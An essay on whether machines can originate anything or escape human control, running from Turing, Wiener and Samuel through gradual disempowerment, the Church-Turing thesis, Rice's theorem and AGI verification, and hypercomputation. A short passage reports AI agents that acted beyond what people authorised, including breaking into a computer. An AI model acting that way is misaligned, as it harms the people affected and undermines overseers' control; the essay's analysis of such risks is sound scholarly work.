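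In 1950 Turing considered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out in a hurry what they would do. A critic could say that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and was no credit to the machine. Turing answered that the same would be true if a person or a book surprised him. He thought the objection rested on a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. The mistake is to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, when in fact someone can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

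His other answer was that a machine could learn. He proposed building one like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In a BBC talk in 1951, he said that if a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating it. In another lecture that year, he said the learning had to be genuine. A teacher could arrange the machine's experiences so that it developed into a form chosen beforehand, but he called this "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside the machine.

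*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) contrasts this with the work of Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s. Weizenbaum scripted the prompts himself instead of having the program learn, because he wanted to find out whether people would attribute intelligence to a very simple program. Lovelace's description fits ELIZA well, since anything wise in its replies came from Weizenbaum or the user. It fits much less well for a program that has learned things nobody wrote, chose or foresaw.

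The fact that everything a machine does has outside causes doesn't seem enough to show that it originates nothing. Human composers have parents and teachers, so if outside causes ruled out originality, it is hard to see how they could be original either.

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this view gave people false confidence that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

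Wiener's main example was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would gain and their freedom to move, and gives each factor a fixed weight. A learning program also adjusts the weights to fit past games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers. He concluded that they escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

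Losing at checkers is much less serious than losing control of a country, and the programmer can still switch off the computer. Wiener's more serious argument was about speed. He accepted that people may in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but they may do so only after the machine has finished its task. A driver whose senses worked too slowly would hit the wall before deciding to brake. The owner of a bottle factory run by a machine for maximum output might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A mistake by a war machine trained on war games could do much more harm. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country.

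Wiener made one claim that sounds like a logical barrier to human control. He called the wish for a slave who is both intelligent and obedient "self-contradictory", because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. But the Greek slave presumably had wishes of his own, and there's no contradiction in a brilliant servant whose only wish is to serve. Following an order to the letter does conflict with using judgement about what the master would want, and a servant who uses judgement may be more loyal than one who follows the letter. Wiener overstated this practical problem about giving orders by calling it a contradiction.

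Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply, in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Except when a machine malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
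2. So anything it seems to intend is either what the programmer intended or a "subsidiary" intention that follows from this by the programmer's rules.
3. An intention that comes entirely from somebody else is not a will of one's own.

Samuel concluded from this that a gap must "logically" remain between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will. He said that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

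Samuel's own program is a problem for the first premise. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, *Fortune*, 1964) explains that Samuel gave it one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes and another for improving its judgement of positions. It soon beat him consistently. Samuel put in the rules for learning, but he can't have put in a skill he didn't have. The skill did follow from his rules and the games the program had played, but if that counts as putting it in, then "put in" covers everything that affects the machine, intended or not. In that sense, whatever comes out of a person was also put in.

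The second premise may be true, but it doesn't ensure that the machine does only what people want. Wanting a result doesn't mean wanting everything that would help bring it about. The factory owner wants bottles, and maximum production means buying more glass and filling every warehouse, but he doesn't want to go bankrupt. So pursuing a "subsidiary" intention can defeat the wish it came from.

The third premise faces a difficulty that Burck also reports. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that genes program people at birth, and that people's talents and traits then depend on what they absorb from life. If they were right, human intentions also come from elsewhere, yet people have wills. Samuel would say that this makes the human will an illusion, but many philosophers are compatibilists, who believe that a will can be real even if it works entirely mechanically. On their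 view, you have a will if you act on your own reasons in the right way, wherever those reasons came from. Compatibilists may doubt that any present machine meets this standard, but they can accept that one could without believing in magic.

So Samuel showed at most that following instructions, however complicated, does not amount to having a will. He did not show that a machine with a will involves a contradiction. According to Burck, he even accepted an apparent exception, acknowledging that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, which is a tiny chance but not zero. Cost is a practical obstacle whether copying the brain's cells and connections would take more than $1 quintillion, as Burck estimates, or about $1 trillion at most, as the numbers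 and prices he gives imply.

Two decades later, Samuel commented on a paper from Wiener's more optimistic period. In 1952 Wiener had himself denied that the dangers of machines came from an independent will, and had blamed human stupidity. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified, but also that Wiener had underestimated computers and "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible". The same criticism applies to Samuel's own use of "logically".

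The bigger problem for Samuel is that Wiener's warning did not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will, and it still ruins its owner. Even if Samuel is right that machines have no will, Wiener could still be right that people can lose control of them.

### Having a will, pursuing a goal and doing harm by accident

Having a will here means choosing one's own ends and being able to reconsider them. Pursuing a goal takes much less. A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, and Hong notes that in Wiener's cybernetics there was no essential difference between this and a person's intentional movement, since feedback explains both. But the torpedo cannot reconsider whether to sink the ship. Some things also have large effects without pursuing any goal. A flood can take a town from its inhabitants, and the lack of a goal doesn't make their loss any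 smaller.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot want to rule because they cannot have a will. Their case depends on a wider claim that nobody can model systems as complex as the human mind. If they are right, no machine will ever be a tyrant in the way a person can be. But even if "ruling" requires a will by definition, people could still lose the power to decide what happens.

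The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories about AI taking over project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, but in his view intelligent systems need not have one. This is a good reply to the claim that a clever machine must want power, but it doesn't show that no machine will ever seek it. A machine without the drive might still take control of something to achieve another goal.

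Wiener worried about the goals people give to machines. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a chapter on ethics and AI in education, quotes his advice that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had been giving similar advice since 1949, when, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he drafted an essay for the *New York Times* that drew on old fables about wishes. In one of them, which he used again in 1960, a man wishes on a monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The paw did as he asked, and the harm in the story does not depend on the paw hating him.

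In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted beyond what people had authorised. These disclosures show that a machine can exceed its instructions whether or not it has a will. They don't show that the agents had a will, since a program that pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means would behave the same way. Samuel could describe each case as a subsidiary intention, a badly written instruction or a malfunction. He might be correct, but the description wouldn't reduce the harm to someone whose computer an agent had broken into.

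### How people could lose control to nobody

In all these examples, a particular machine does something its owner would have stopped. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no machine disobeyed anyone. It starts from the fact that economies and governments have always needed people. Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, resign, refuse to fight or stop paying.

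Suppose machines become cheaper and better than people at most of this work. Companies replace their staff because their competitors are doing so. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The state collects more of its taxes from automated companies and less from workers, and it can run its offices and army with fewer people, so it has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Culture could also come to depend less on people if machines write most of what people read and increasingly write for one another. These changes strengthen each other, since companies with more money can buy more political influence, and the laws they obtain can make it easier to replace more people. Each step may be legal, and sensible for whoever takes it. In the end, people may still own shares and vote but have little influence through either.

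Parts of this argument are old. According to Hong, the critic Lewis Mumford wrote in 1964 that large technical systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who might disobey, and he thought automation had at last removed it. The microbiologist René Dubos remarked that technology could not in theory escape human control, but that "in practice it is proceeding on an essentially independent course". One of the fears of 1964 that Burck listed was that computers would tempt people to give up important decisions, including moral ones. Wiener had the same temptation in mind when he told an interviewer that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness" (U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*).

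Kulveit and colleagues do not prove that any of this will happen. Voters could act while they still have power, for example by taxing automated companies and sharing out the money, or by keeping people in charge of the army. If machines reliably served the people who used them, citizens could also use them to notice what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would discourage restraint, because a country or company that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not. How far it would fall behind depends on how much better the machines are and on whether rivals can agree to the same limits, not on whether a machine can want anything.

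## What the Church-Turing thesis says and does not say

A machine may not need understanding or will to do a clerk's work, but it still has to produce the right results. In the 1930s, mathematicians proved that there are some results no Turing machine can produce. Their proofs leave open whether a person, or some other kind of machine, could produce them. People often try to answer that question with the Church-Turing thesis, which covers much less than they suppose.

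### What a clerk can calculate

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward the thesis independently in 1936. It concerns what mathematicians call effective methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), which its author revised in 2023, a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. Anyone who follows it without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
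3. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight or ingenuity from that person.

Long division is an effective method, but "look at the accounts until something strikes you as odd" is not.

The thesis is that if an effective method exists for working out the values of a function, a Turing machine can compute that function. A function pairs each input with one output, as a tax table pairs each income with an amount of tax. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow any Turing machine's rules by hand. The thesis assumes an idealised human clerk with unlimited patience, time and paper.

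Turing argued for the thesis by asking what such a clerk can do at any one moment. He assumed that she can recognise only a finite number of symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and move her attention only a limited distance at a time. She changes one symbol at a time, and only while she is looking at it. Her next action depends entirely on the symbols in view and her state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter. A finite table could therefore list what she does in every situation. A Turing machine can follow the same table, although it may need several small moves where she makes one.

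Turing argued that a written note could replace the clerk's state of mind, which might seem too rich to put in a table. The clerk could stop after every step, as long as she left herself a note explaining how to carry on.

There are two other main pieces of evidence for the thesis. First, every exact definition that people have proposed of what a clerk can calculate picks out the same functions as Turing's, including Church's, which used repeated substitution in formulas and looked nothing like a Turing machine. Second, nobody has found a function that a clerk could calculate by rule but a Turing machine could not.

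Neither of these is conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. A narrower class of functions once seemed as if it might include everything calculable, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it in 1928. Turing's analysis is stronger evidence because it starts from what clerks do. It persuaded Kurt Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel later objected, however, that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

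Logicians still disagree about whether anyone can prove the thesis. Stephen Kleene, who named it, thought nobody could, because "what a clerk can calculate" is a vague notion. Elliott Mendelson replied that everybody accepts the proof of the converse, that a clerk can calculate whatever a Turing machine can, though it involves the same vague notion. In 2013 Saul Kripke offered an argument with three premises: a calculation is a kind of deduction, every mathematical deduction fits into a standard system called first-order logic, and a Turing machine can find every proof in that system. Others have derived the thesis from axioms about calculation.

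Turing thought "propaganda" more appropriate than proof for such a statement. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, agree with him, because each supposed proof rests on something unproved, such as Kripke's second step or the claim that the axioms capture everything a clerk can do. They seem right, but the lack of a proof gives little reason to doubt the thesis.

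### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds up a column of figures, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. A checker that could determine which will happen for any program and any input would be useful. Martin Davis formulated the problem of finding such a checker, called the "halting problem", in the early 1950s, though many people credit Turing with it.

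No program can solve it. Suppose somebody had written a checker that always answers, and always answers correctly. We could then use it to write another program, which we can call Contrary:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It asks the checker whether that program would halt if someone gave it its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers "it halts", Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers "it runs forever", Contrary halts.

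Contrary can be given its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own text. If the checker outputs that Contrary halts on this input, Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs that Contrary runs forever, Contrary halts. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

This impossibility is logical, so better computers won't remove it. But it rules out only a program that is right about every case. A checker can still be right about millions of programs and answer "don't know" about the rest.

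### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved more generally that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every possible payroll program, whether it would ever pay someone who has left the firm. Given any program that may or may not halt, a programmer could write a payroll program that runs it and then pays a former employee. The payroll program would make that payment exactly when the other program halts. A checker that could always predict such payments would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

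Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text. A checker can easily tell, for example, whether a program is more than 100 lines long. The theorem also doesn't stop the firm from finding out whether one particular payroll program is safe. The firm could insist on a program written simply enough for someone to prove that it never pays former employees.

This matters for claims that AI can never be safe. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI, defined there as a system that can express every computable function and modify itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it is safe, or whether a safe one will remain safe after its next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any fixed, finite system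 can be checked in principle, though the check may take too long to be practical.

The theorem concerns every possible AI system, but engineers need to certify only the ones they want to use. They could also forbid a system to change itself unless it supplied a proof that the change was safe. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality. That loss may matter, but the theorem doesn't establish how large it is, or whether a system restricted in this way could still do an accountant's job. Employers can't certify people either, and they hire accountants without proof that those accountants will never embezzle.

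### Why these theorems give humans no advantage

The halting problem would prevent machines from replacing humans in a job only if humans could do something that no program can. Turing answered the mathematical objection, which appeals to such limits on machines, by saying that nobody had proved humans are free of them.

A program could try one combination after another of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and halt if it found that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody knew for certain whether the program would halt until Andrew Wiles proved, more than 350 years later, that it would not. Wiles's proof was a great human achievement, but it settled one case, and the halting theorem allows programs to settle single cases too.

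The Church-Turing thesis applies to a person who follows fixed rules, so she cannot decide every case any more than a Turing machine can. If she relies on insight, the thesis doesn't cover her, but someone must still show that her insight would give the right answer about every program. Programmers' experience with their own software suggests it would not. Penrose tries to supply the missing proof from Gödel's theorem, and his argument needs separate treatment.

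### The Church-Turing fallacy

The opposite mistake is to use the thesis to argue that computers can do everything minds do. In *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes this mistake as supposing that the thesis, or another of Church's or Turing's ideas, implies that the mind can be explained computationally. He credits Copeland with the term "Church-Turing fallacy".

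The Church-Turing thesis covers only what a clerk could calculate by rule, so it does not by itself show that a Turing machine can do whatever the brain does. The usual argument for that conclusion is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever is calculable and that the brain works in some orderly way. The argument also needs the premise that a clerk could, in principle, calculate by rule everything the brain does, which is the point in dispute.

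Distinguished philosophers have made this mistake. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes John Searle's 1992 claim that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that, according to Turing's results, a standard computer with enough memory and time could display any systematic pattern of responses. The halting problem shows that this is false. Answering "yes" for every program that halts and "no" for every program that doesn't is a systematic pattern, but no standard computer can produce it. Daniel Dennett credited Turing with proving that his universal machine can compute anything that a computer of any design can, but Turing had proved this only for Turing machines.

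In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes finding the fallacy in his own entry on AI in a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science, when he was about to publish an article criticising it. In the printed entry, computers "can reproduce mental processes" if Turing's thesis is correct. He had written that, for this to follow, the theory that mental processes are computations also had to be correct. Somebody deleted that condition during editing and ran two of his sentences together, and he never received proofs to check.

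The same confusion can make machines look weaker than they are. Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life, wrote that Turing had proved nobody can specify a machine that solves the halting problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the proof shows only that such a machine would not be a Turing machine.

### Algorithms and speed

Researchers have since given the name "Church-Turing thesis" to several stronger claims. Copeland and Shagrir separate them as follows:

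| Version | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A Turing machine can compute whatever a clerk could calculate by rule | Almost everyone accepts it |
| Algorithmic | Some program in a language equivalent to a Turing machine can express every algorithm | Widely assumed, but depends on what counts as an algorithm |
| Extended | A Turing machine can efficiently simulate any reasonable computer | In doubt because of quantum computers |
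| Modest physical | A Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing system computes | Unknown |
| Bold physical | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | Unknown |
| Super-bold physical | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of the behaviour of every physical system, to any chosen accuracy | Unknown |

The algorithmic version of the thesis goes beyond clerks because computer scientists now study algorithms that no clerk could carry out. Some use many processors at once, and others use enzymes or slime mould. A Turing machine cannot put out a tentacle as slime mould does, but the algorithmic version claims that a Turing machine program can get from the same inputs to the same outputs by some other route. Turing's argument about the clerk doesn't establish this, since he assumed that she changes one symbol at a time, and a parallel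 machine can change any number at once.

The extended version is about efficiency. In one form, which Andrew Yao stated in 2003, it says that if any device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can do it in T<sup>k</sup> steps, where k is fixed for that problem. If k were 2, a task that took another device 1,000 steps would take a Turing machine at most a million.

Peter Shor's method for finding the prime factors of large numbers may be a counterexample. On a quantum computer, its steps would increase only as a fixed power of the length of the number being factored, while the steps in every known method for ordinary computers increase much faster. But nobody has proved that there is no fast method for ordinary computers, and Shor's method needs a large quantum computer that can correct its own errors. Some computer scientists doubt that such a computer is physically reasonable.

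Recent experiments on other tasks have strengthened the case against the extended version. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that quantum devices have already beaten ordinary computers at producing samples from random quantum circuits, although loopholes remain if nature behaves as if it were trying to mislead the experimenters. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) is more cautious, noting that such claims depend on what existing or foreseeable ordinary computers could do and are therefore more delicate than the theory. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) points out that nearly every claimed quantum speed-up rests on a well-supported but unproven assumption.

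If the extended version is false because quantum computers are faster, their speed would add to what machines can do, since a quantum computer is itself a machine. The original limit would still hold, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything a quantum computer can.

### What physical systems do

In 1985 two physicists extended the thesis to nature as a whole. Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers are as computationally powerful as any physical system can be, and so can simulate any such system. David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that is finitely realisable.

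Deutsch saw that his principle would be false if the universal machine were a Turing machine. In classical physics, quantities such as the angle of a pendulum vary continuously. There are more possible angles than programs, so for most angles no program can print the endless decimals of the exact value. Deutsch therefore introduced a universal quantum computer and said, without proof, that it could perfectly simulate any finite physical system.

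Copeland and Shagrir's bold version of the thesis keeps the Turing machine but accepts approximate simulation, provided it can be made as accurate as you like. To simulate a pendulum, for example, a computer must get the angle right to any finite number of decimal places you choose. For most work, as in Turing's imitation game, the difference between this and an exact simulation hardly matters. Deutsch's principle later became a premise in arguments that a computer could simulate a brain.

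The bold version might be false. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from a computable state, obeys a familiar equation and then behaves in an uncomputable way. Nobody knows whether that starting state is physically possible. Randomness is another difficulty, because no Turing machine can calculate an endless sequence of truly random digits. But this wouldn't prevent machines from replacing people, since engineers can connect a computer to a random physical source.

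The super-bold version can be false even if the bold one is true. A simulation might give the planets' positions on any date you choose, but whether the solar system will always be stable depends on every future date, just as whether a program runs forever depends on every future step. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how the particles in a material interact, whether the material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof builds the halting problem into an imaginary material, which they admitted was artificial.

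The modest version is the safest of the three, because the other two imply it. Robin Gandy supported something close to it in 1980 by proving that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a step-by-step machine does, provided that the machine's parts have a minimum size, its signals have a maximum speed, and a few similar conditions hold. His proof does not cover analogue machines, and later writers found step-by-step machines that do not meet his conditions.

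Copeland and Shagrir knew of "not a shred of evidence" that the super-bold version is false in the actual universe, but they thought it premature to call it true. They conclude that nobody knows whether any of the physical versions is true. More recent work has not changed this:

- *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) calls the physical thesis an unproven default hypothesis and works out a consequence of it, which is that there are strict limits on how fast anything in nature can grow or shrink.
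- *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) reports that it is still not known which version is correct, if any.
- *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats the thesis as a separate claim for each physical theory, true for some and perhaps false for others.
- *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) assumes only a narrow version, for certain laboratory procedures, and warns that a procedure can work in practice without anyone having proved that it is computable.

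We may be unable to settle the question by testing a device. Suppose a box had correctly answered a million questions about whether programs halt. An ordinary computer with those million answers stored in its memory would have done just as well. To believe that the box would be right about every program, you would also have to trust a physical theory of how it worked.

### Machines that would go beyond Turing's

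A hypercomputer is a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The simplest imaginary one is a Turing machine that keeps speeding up. Its first step takes a minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program halts, it writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program halts, so the answer is correct after two minutes.

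There is no contradiction in this. The proof about Contrary doesn't apply, because the speeding machine answers questions about ordinary programs, not about machines like itself. So the halting problem is not a logical limit on every conceivable machine. The obstacle is physical, because by about the seventieth step the machine would have less time per step than light takes to cross an atom.

Relativistic computers avoid this by using gravity's effect on the passage of time. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) considers one that uses a rotating black hole. In the version that Copeland and Shagrir describe, a computer on Earth runs the program in question and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer travels into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As she approaches it, more and more time passes on Earth for each second on her watch, until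 the computer's endless future fits into, say, an hour of hers. If no signal has reached her by then, the program never halts.

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that the forces once expected to tear her apart are negligible in a slowly rotating black hole. More serious problems remain. Etesi and Németi acknowledge that the inner boundary she has to reach amplifies every small disturbance without limit. This led physicists to suppose that nothing could cross it, but Etesi and Németi also cite a more careful analysis by Amos Ori of how much a traveller would be distorted. *Hypercomputation* (2012) notes that the scheme ignores the evaporation of black holes. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) adds that it conflicts with Penrose's cosmic censorship conjecture and that getting the signal to the observer is difficult. The computer on Earth would also need power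 and memory forever, long after the Sun had died.

Even if the traveller learns whether the program halts, she might be unable to tell anyone. Németi thinks she could come out of the black hole unharmed on a carefully chosen path, but *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that she must cross a horizon from which neither matter nor light can escape.

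Another proposal is an analogue machine that stores infinitely precise numbers. In 1971 Fred Abramson described a Turing machine that can hold any real number, with all its decimals, on a single square of its tape. One number could then contain the answer to every halting question, with a 1 in the nth decimal place if the nth program halts and a 0 if it doesn't. If you tried to store this number as the length of a metal rod about a metre long, the eleventh decimal place would already be smaller than an atom. Heat would also keep changing the rod's length, and nobody could cut it to the right length without first knowing the answers.

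If someone did overcome these obstacles, machines could do more than anyone now expects. And if human brains turned out to do something uncomputable, that would prove that physical things can do it, and engineers could try to build a machine that works the same way.

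## The argument that a computer could in principle do what a human does

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for thinking machines. The usual argument today starts from the human worker. Suppose an accountant spends her day at a desk, reading messages and documents and sending back replies, tax returns and sets of accounts. The argument has three premises:

1. A physical system, made up of the accountant's brain and body, produces everything she does at work in response to what reaches her senses.
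2. A computer with enough time, enough memory and the right program could simulate this system closely enough for its output to be as good as hers.
3. For much of her work, the simulated output is the product.

If all three premises are true, a computer could in principle do that work. It might still be impossible in practice, because the second premise allows the computer any amount of time and memory and assumes we already have the program.

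The third premise is the least controversial. Dennett's simulated mathematician would print real proofs, and a simulated person could likewise do any job in which people send their work over the internet to clients they never meet. A simulated historian with a digital library could write a real article. But a simulated chemist who mixed simulated chemicals would learn nothing about a new compound unless the simulation already had its chemistry right. Without such a simulation, the computer would need a real laboratory and robot arms.

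### Predicting a person from her parts

The first two premises depend on a more general claim, which some writers call bottom-up predictability. The claim is that if you knew the state of a physical system's smallest parts and the laws that govern them, you could in principle predict what the whole system would do, or at least how likely each outcome was.

Philosophers can accept this claim even if they doubt that physics explains everything. Hilary Putnam argued that calculating the path of every particle in a square peg would not explain why the peg won't fit into a round hole. The calculation would still predict that it won't fit, and a simulation needs only the prediction. Some dualists can accept the claim too, because they think consciousness is nonphysical but has no effect on the body.

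Interactionist dualists have to reject it, because they believe something nonphysical changes what the body does. Descartes thought the soul acted through the pineal gland, and in the 1990s the neuroscientist John Eccles proposed a theory of the mind involving "psychons". On such a view, particles in the accountant's brain would sometimes move in ways that no physical law predicts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism but finds little evidence for this one. He adds that people might be able to imitate or create even nonphysical processes, though this is not obvious, and he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

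In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad described another way in which bottom-up predictability could fail. Some laws might apply to parts only when they belong to a certain kind of whole. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms, for example, might behave differently in water from what the laws for all atoms predict. Within a couple of years, physicists began to explain chemistry with quantum mechanics, which made such laws look unnecessary there. Nobody has enough computing power to check whether the same is true of a whole cell, let alone a brain, so bottom-up predictability is still a working assumption in biology. But even if brains did follow extra laws of this kind, a programmer who discovered them could add them to the simulation, as long as a computer could calculate their effects.

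A computer might not be able to calculate the effects of every physical law. Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle, and if the brain is a hypercomputer, the second premise is false. But there is little sign that the brain has the infinite time or precision that most proposed hypercomputers need. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that a nerve impulse carries only about 2 bits of information, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. Landgrebe and Smith instead reject the second premise because, they argue, nobody can model a system as complex as the mind.

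Randomness in the brain would be a small problem, since a computer can use a random physical source or produce numbers that merely look random. If chance determines which of five good wordings the accountant picks for an email, the computer can pick any of the five. The same applies to free will if free choices look random from the outside.

### If the brain uses unknown physics

Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that it works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that even if no digital computer can simulate the brain, human-level AI doesn't have to be a digital computer, or even to compute. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system. If it is, engineers could in principle build another system that uses the same processes, because the same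 laws of physics apply to artificial and natural objects.

So unknown physics in the brain would be a barrier to digital computers but not to all machines, though it could still be a serious practical obstacle. Engineers might have to grow their machine if the processes occurred only in living nerve tissue, and would in effect have to raise a person if they occurred only in a complete human brain. A machine of that last kind built to work as an accountant would need sleep, about twenty years of education and presumably a salary, so a firm would gain little by replacing a human accountant with it.

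The reply doesn't work against an interactionist dualist, because an engineer could know how to arrange matter into a brain without knowing how to attach a soul to it.

### Chalmers on emulation and evolution

The simulation argument claims only that a machine could do the work. Chalmers uses similar ideas to argue that people will actually build one. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
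2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and for this argument he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries.

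Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, since it might stop people from using a capacity or mean that they never had it. This makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because if cost counts as a defeater, even someone who thinks emulation will always be too expensive can accept it.

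The second premise is the most open to doubt. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a simulation can match physical processes on the smallest scale as closely as you like. But a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain would need so much computing power that probably nobody will ever run one. A practical emulation would have to leave out most of the detail. That may be possible, because most events in the brain involve so many molecules that no single one is likely to matter. A model of the nerve cells might therefore be enough, but nobody yet knows how detailed it would have to be.

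Chalmers also gives an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can say that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't answer this objection, because even if evolution fails on a million similar planets for every one where it succeeds, everyone who asks how likely it was to succeed will live on a planet where it did.

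Gödel raised a more radical doubt in a 1972 letter, predicting that a mathematical theorem would show that the laws of physics were extremely unlikely to form a human body within geological time. He compared the odds with those of the atmosphere separating into its components by chance. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists. He adds that mathematicians are nowhere near able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve. In any case, brains exist, so physics allows them, and the odds would affect only how hard they are to make.

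### A table of every possible day

Another argument avoids nearly all these disputes about the brain. Any function with a finite number of possible inputs is computable, because a programmer could in principle write a table that lists every input beside the correct output. The computer then only has to find the right row. Applied to work, the argument goes like this:

1. The accountant works for a limited time, and her senses have limited precision, so only a finite number of different sequences of inputs could reach her.
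2. For each sequence, there is something that a good accountant would do next.
3. A finite table can list each sequence with that response, and a Turing machine can look it up.

So some Turing machine could do her job for that long. This would be true even if her brain used unknown physics or a soul directed it, because the table lists only what she does.

The philosopher Ned Block defends the assumption about limited precision in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines covering a person's sense organs with a surface that rounds off every signal passing through it, so that a strength of 0.111 becomes 0.11. If the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to what the person thought or did. He also imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Only a finite number of such pictures can arrive in a day,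 but nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason.

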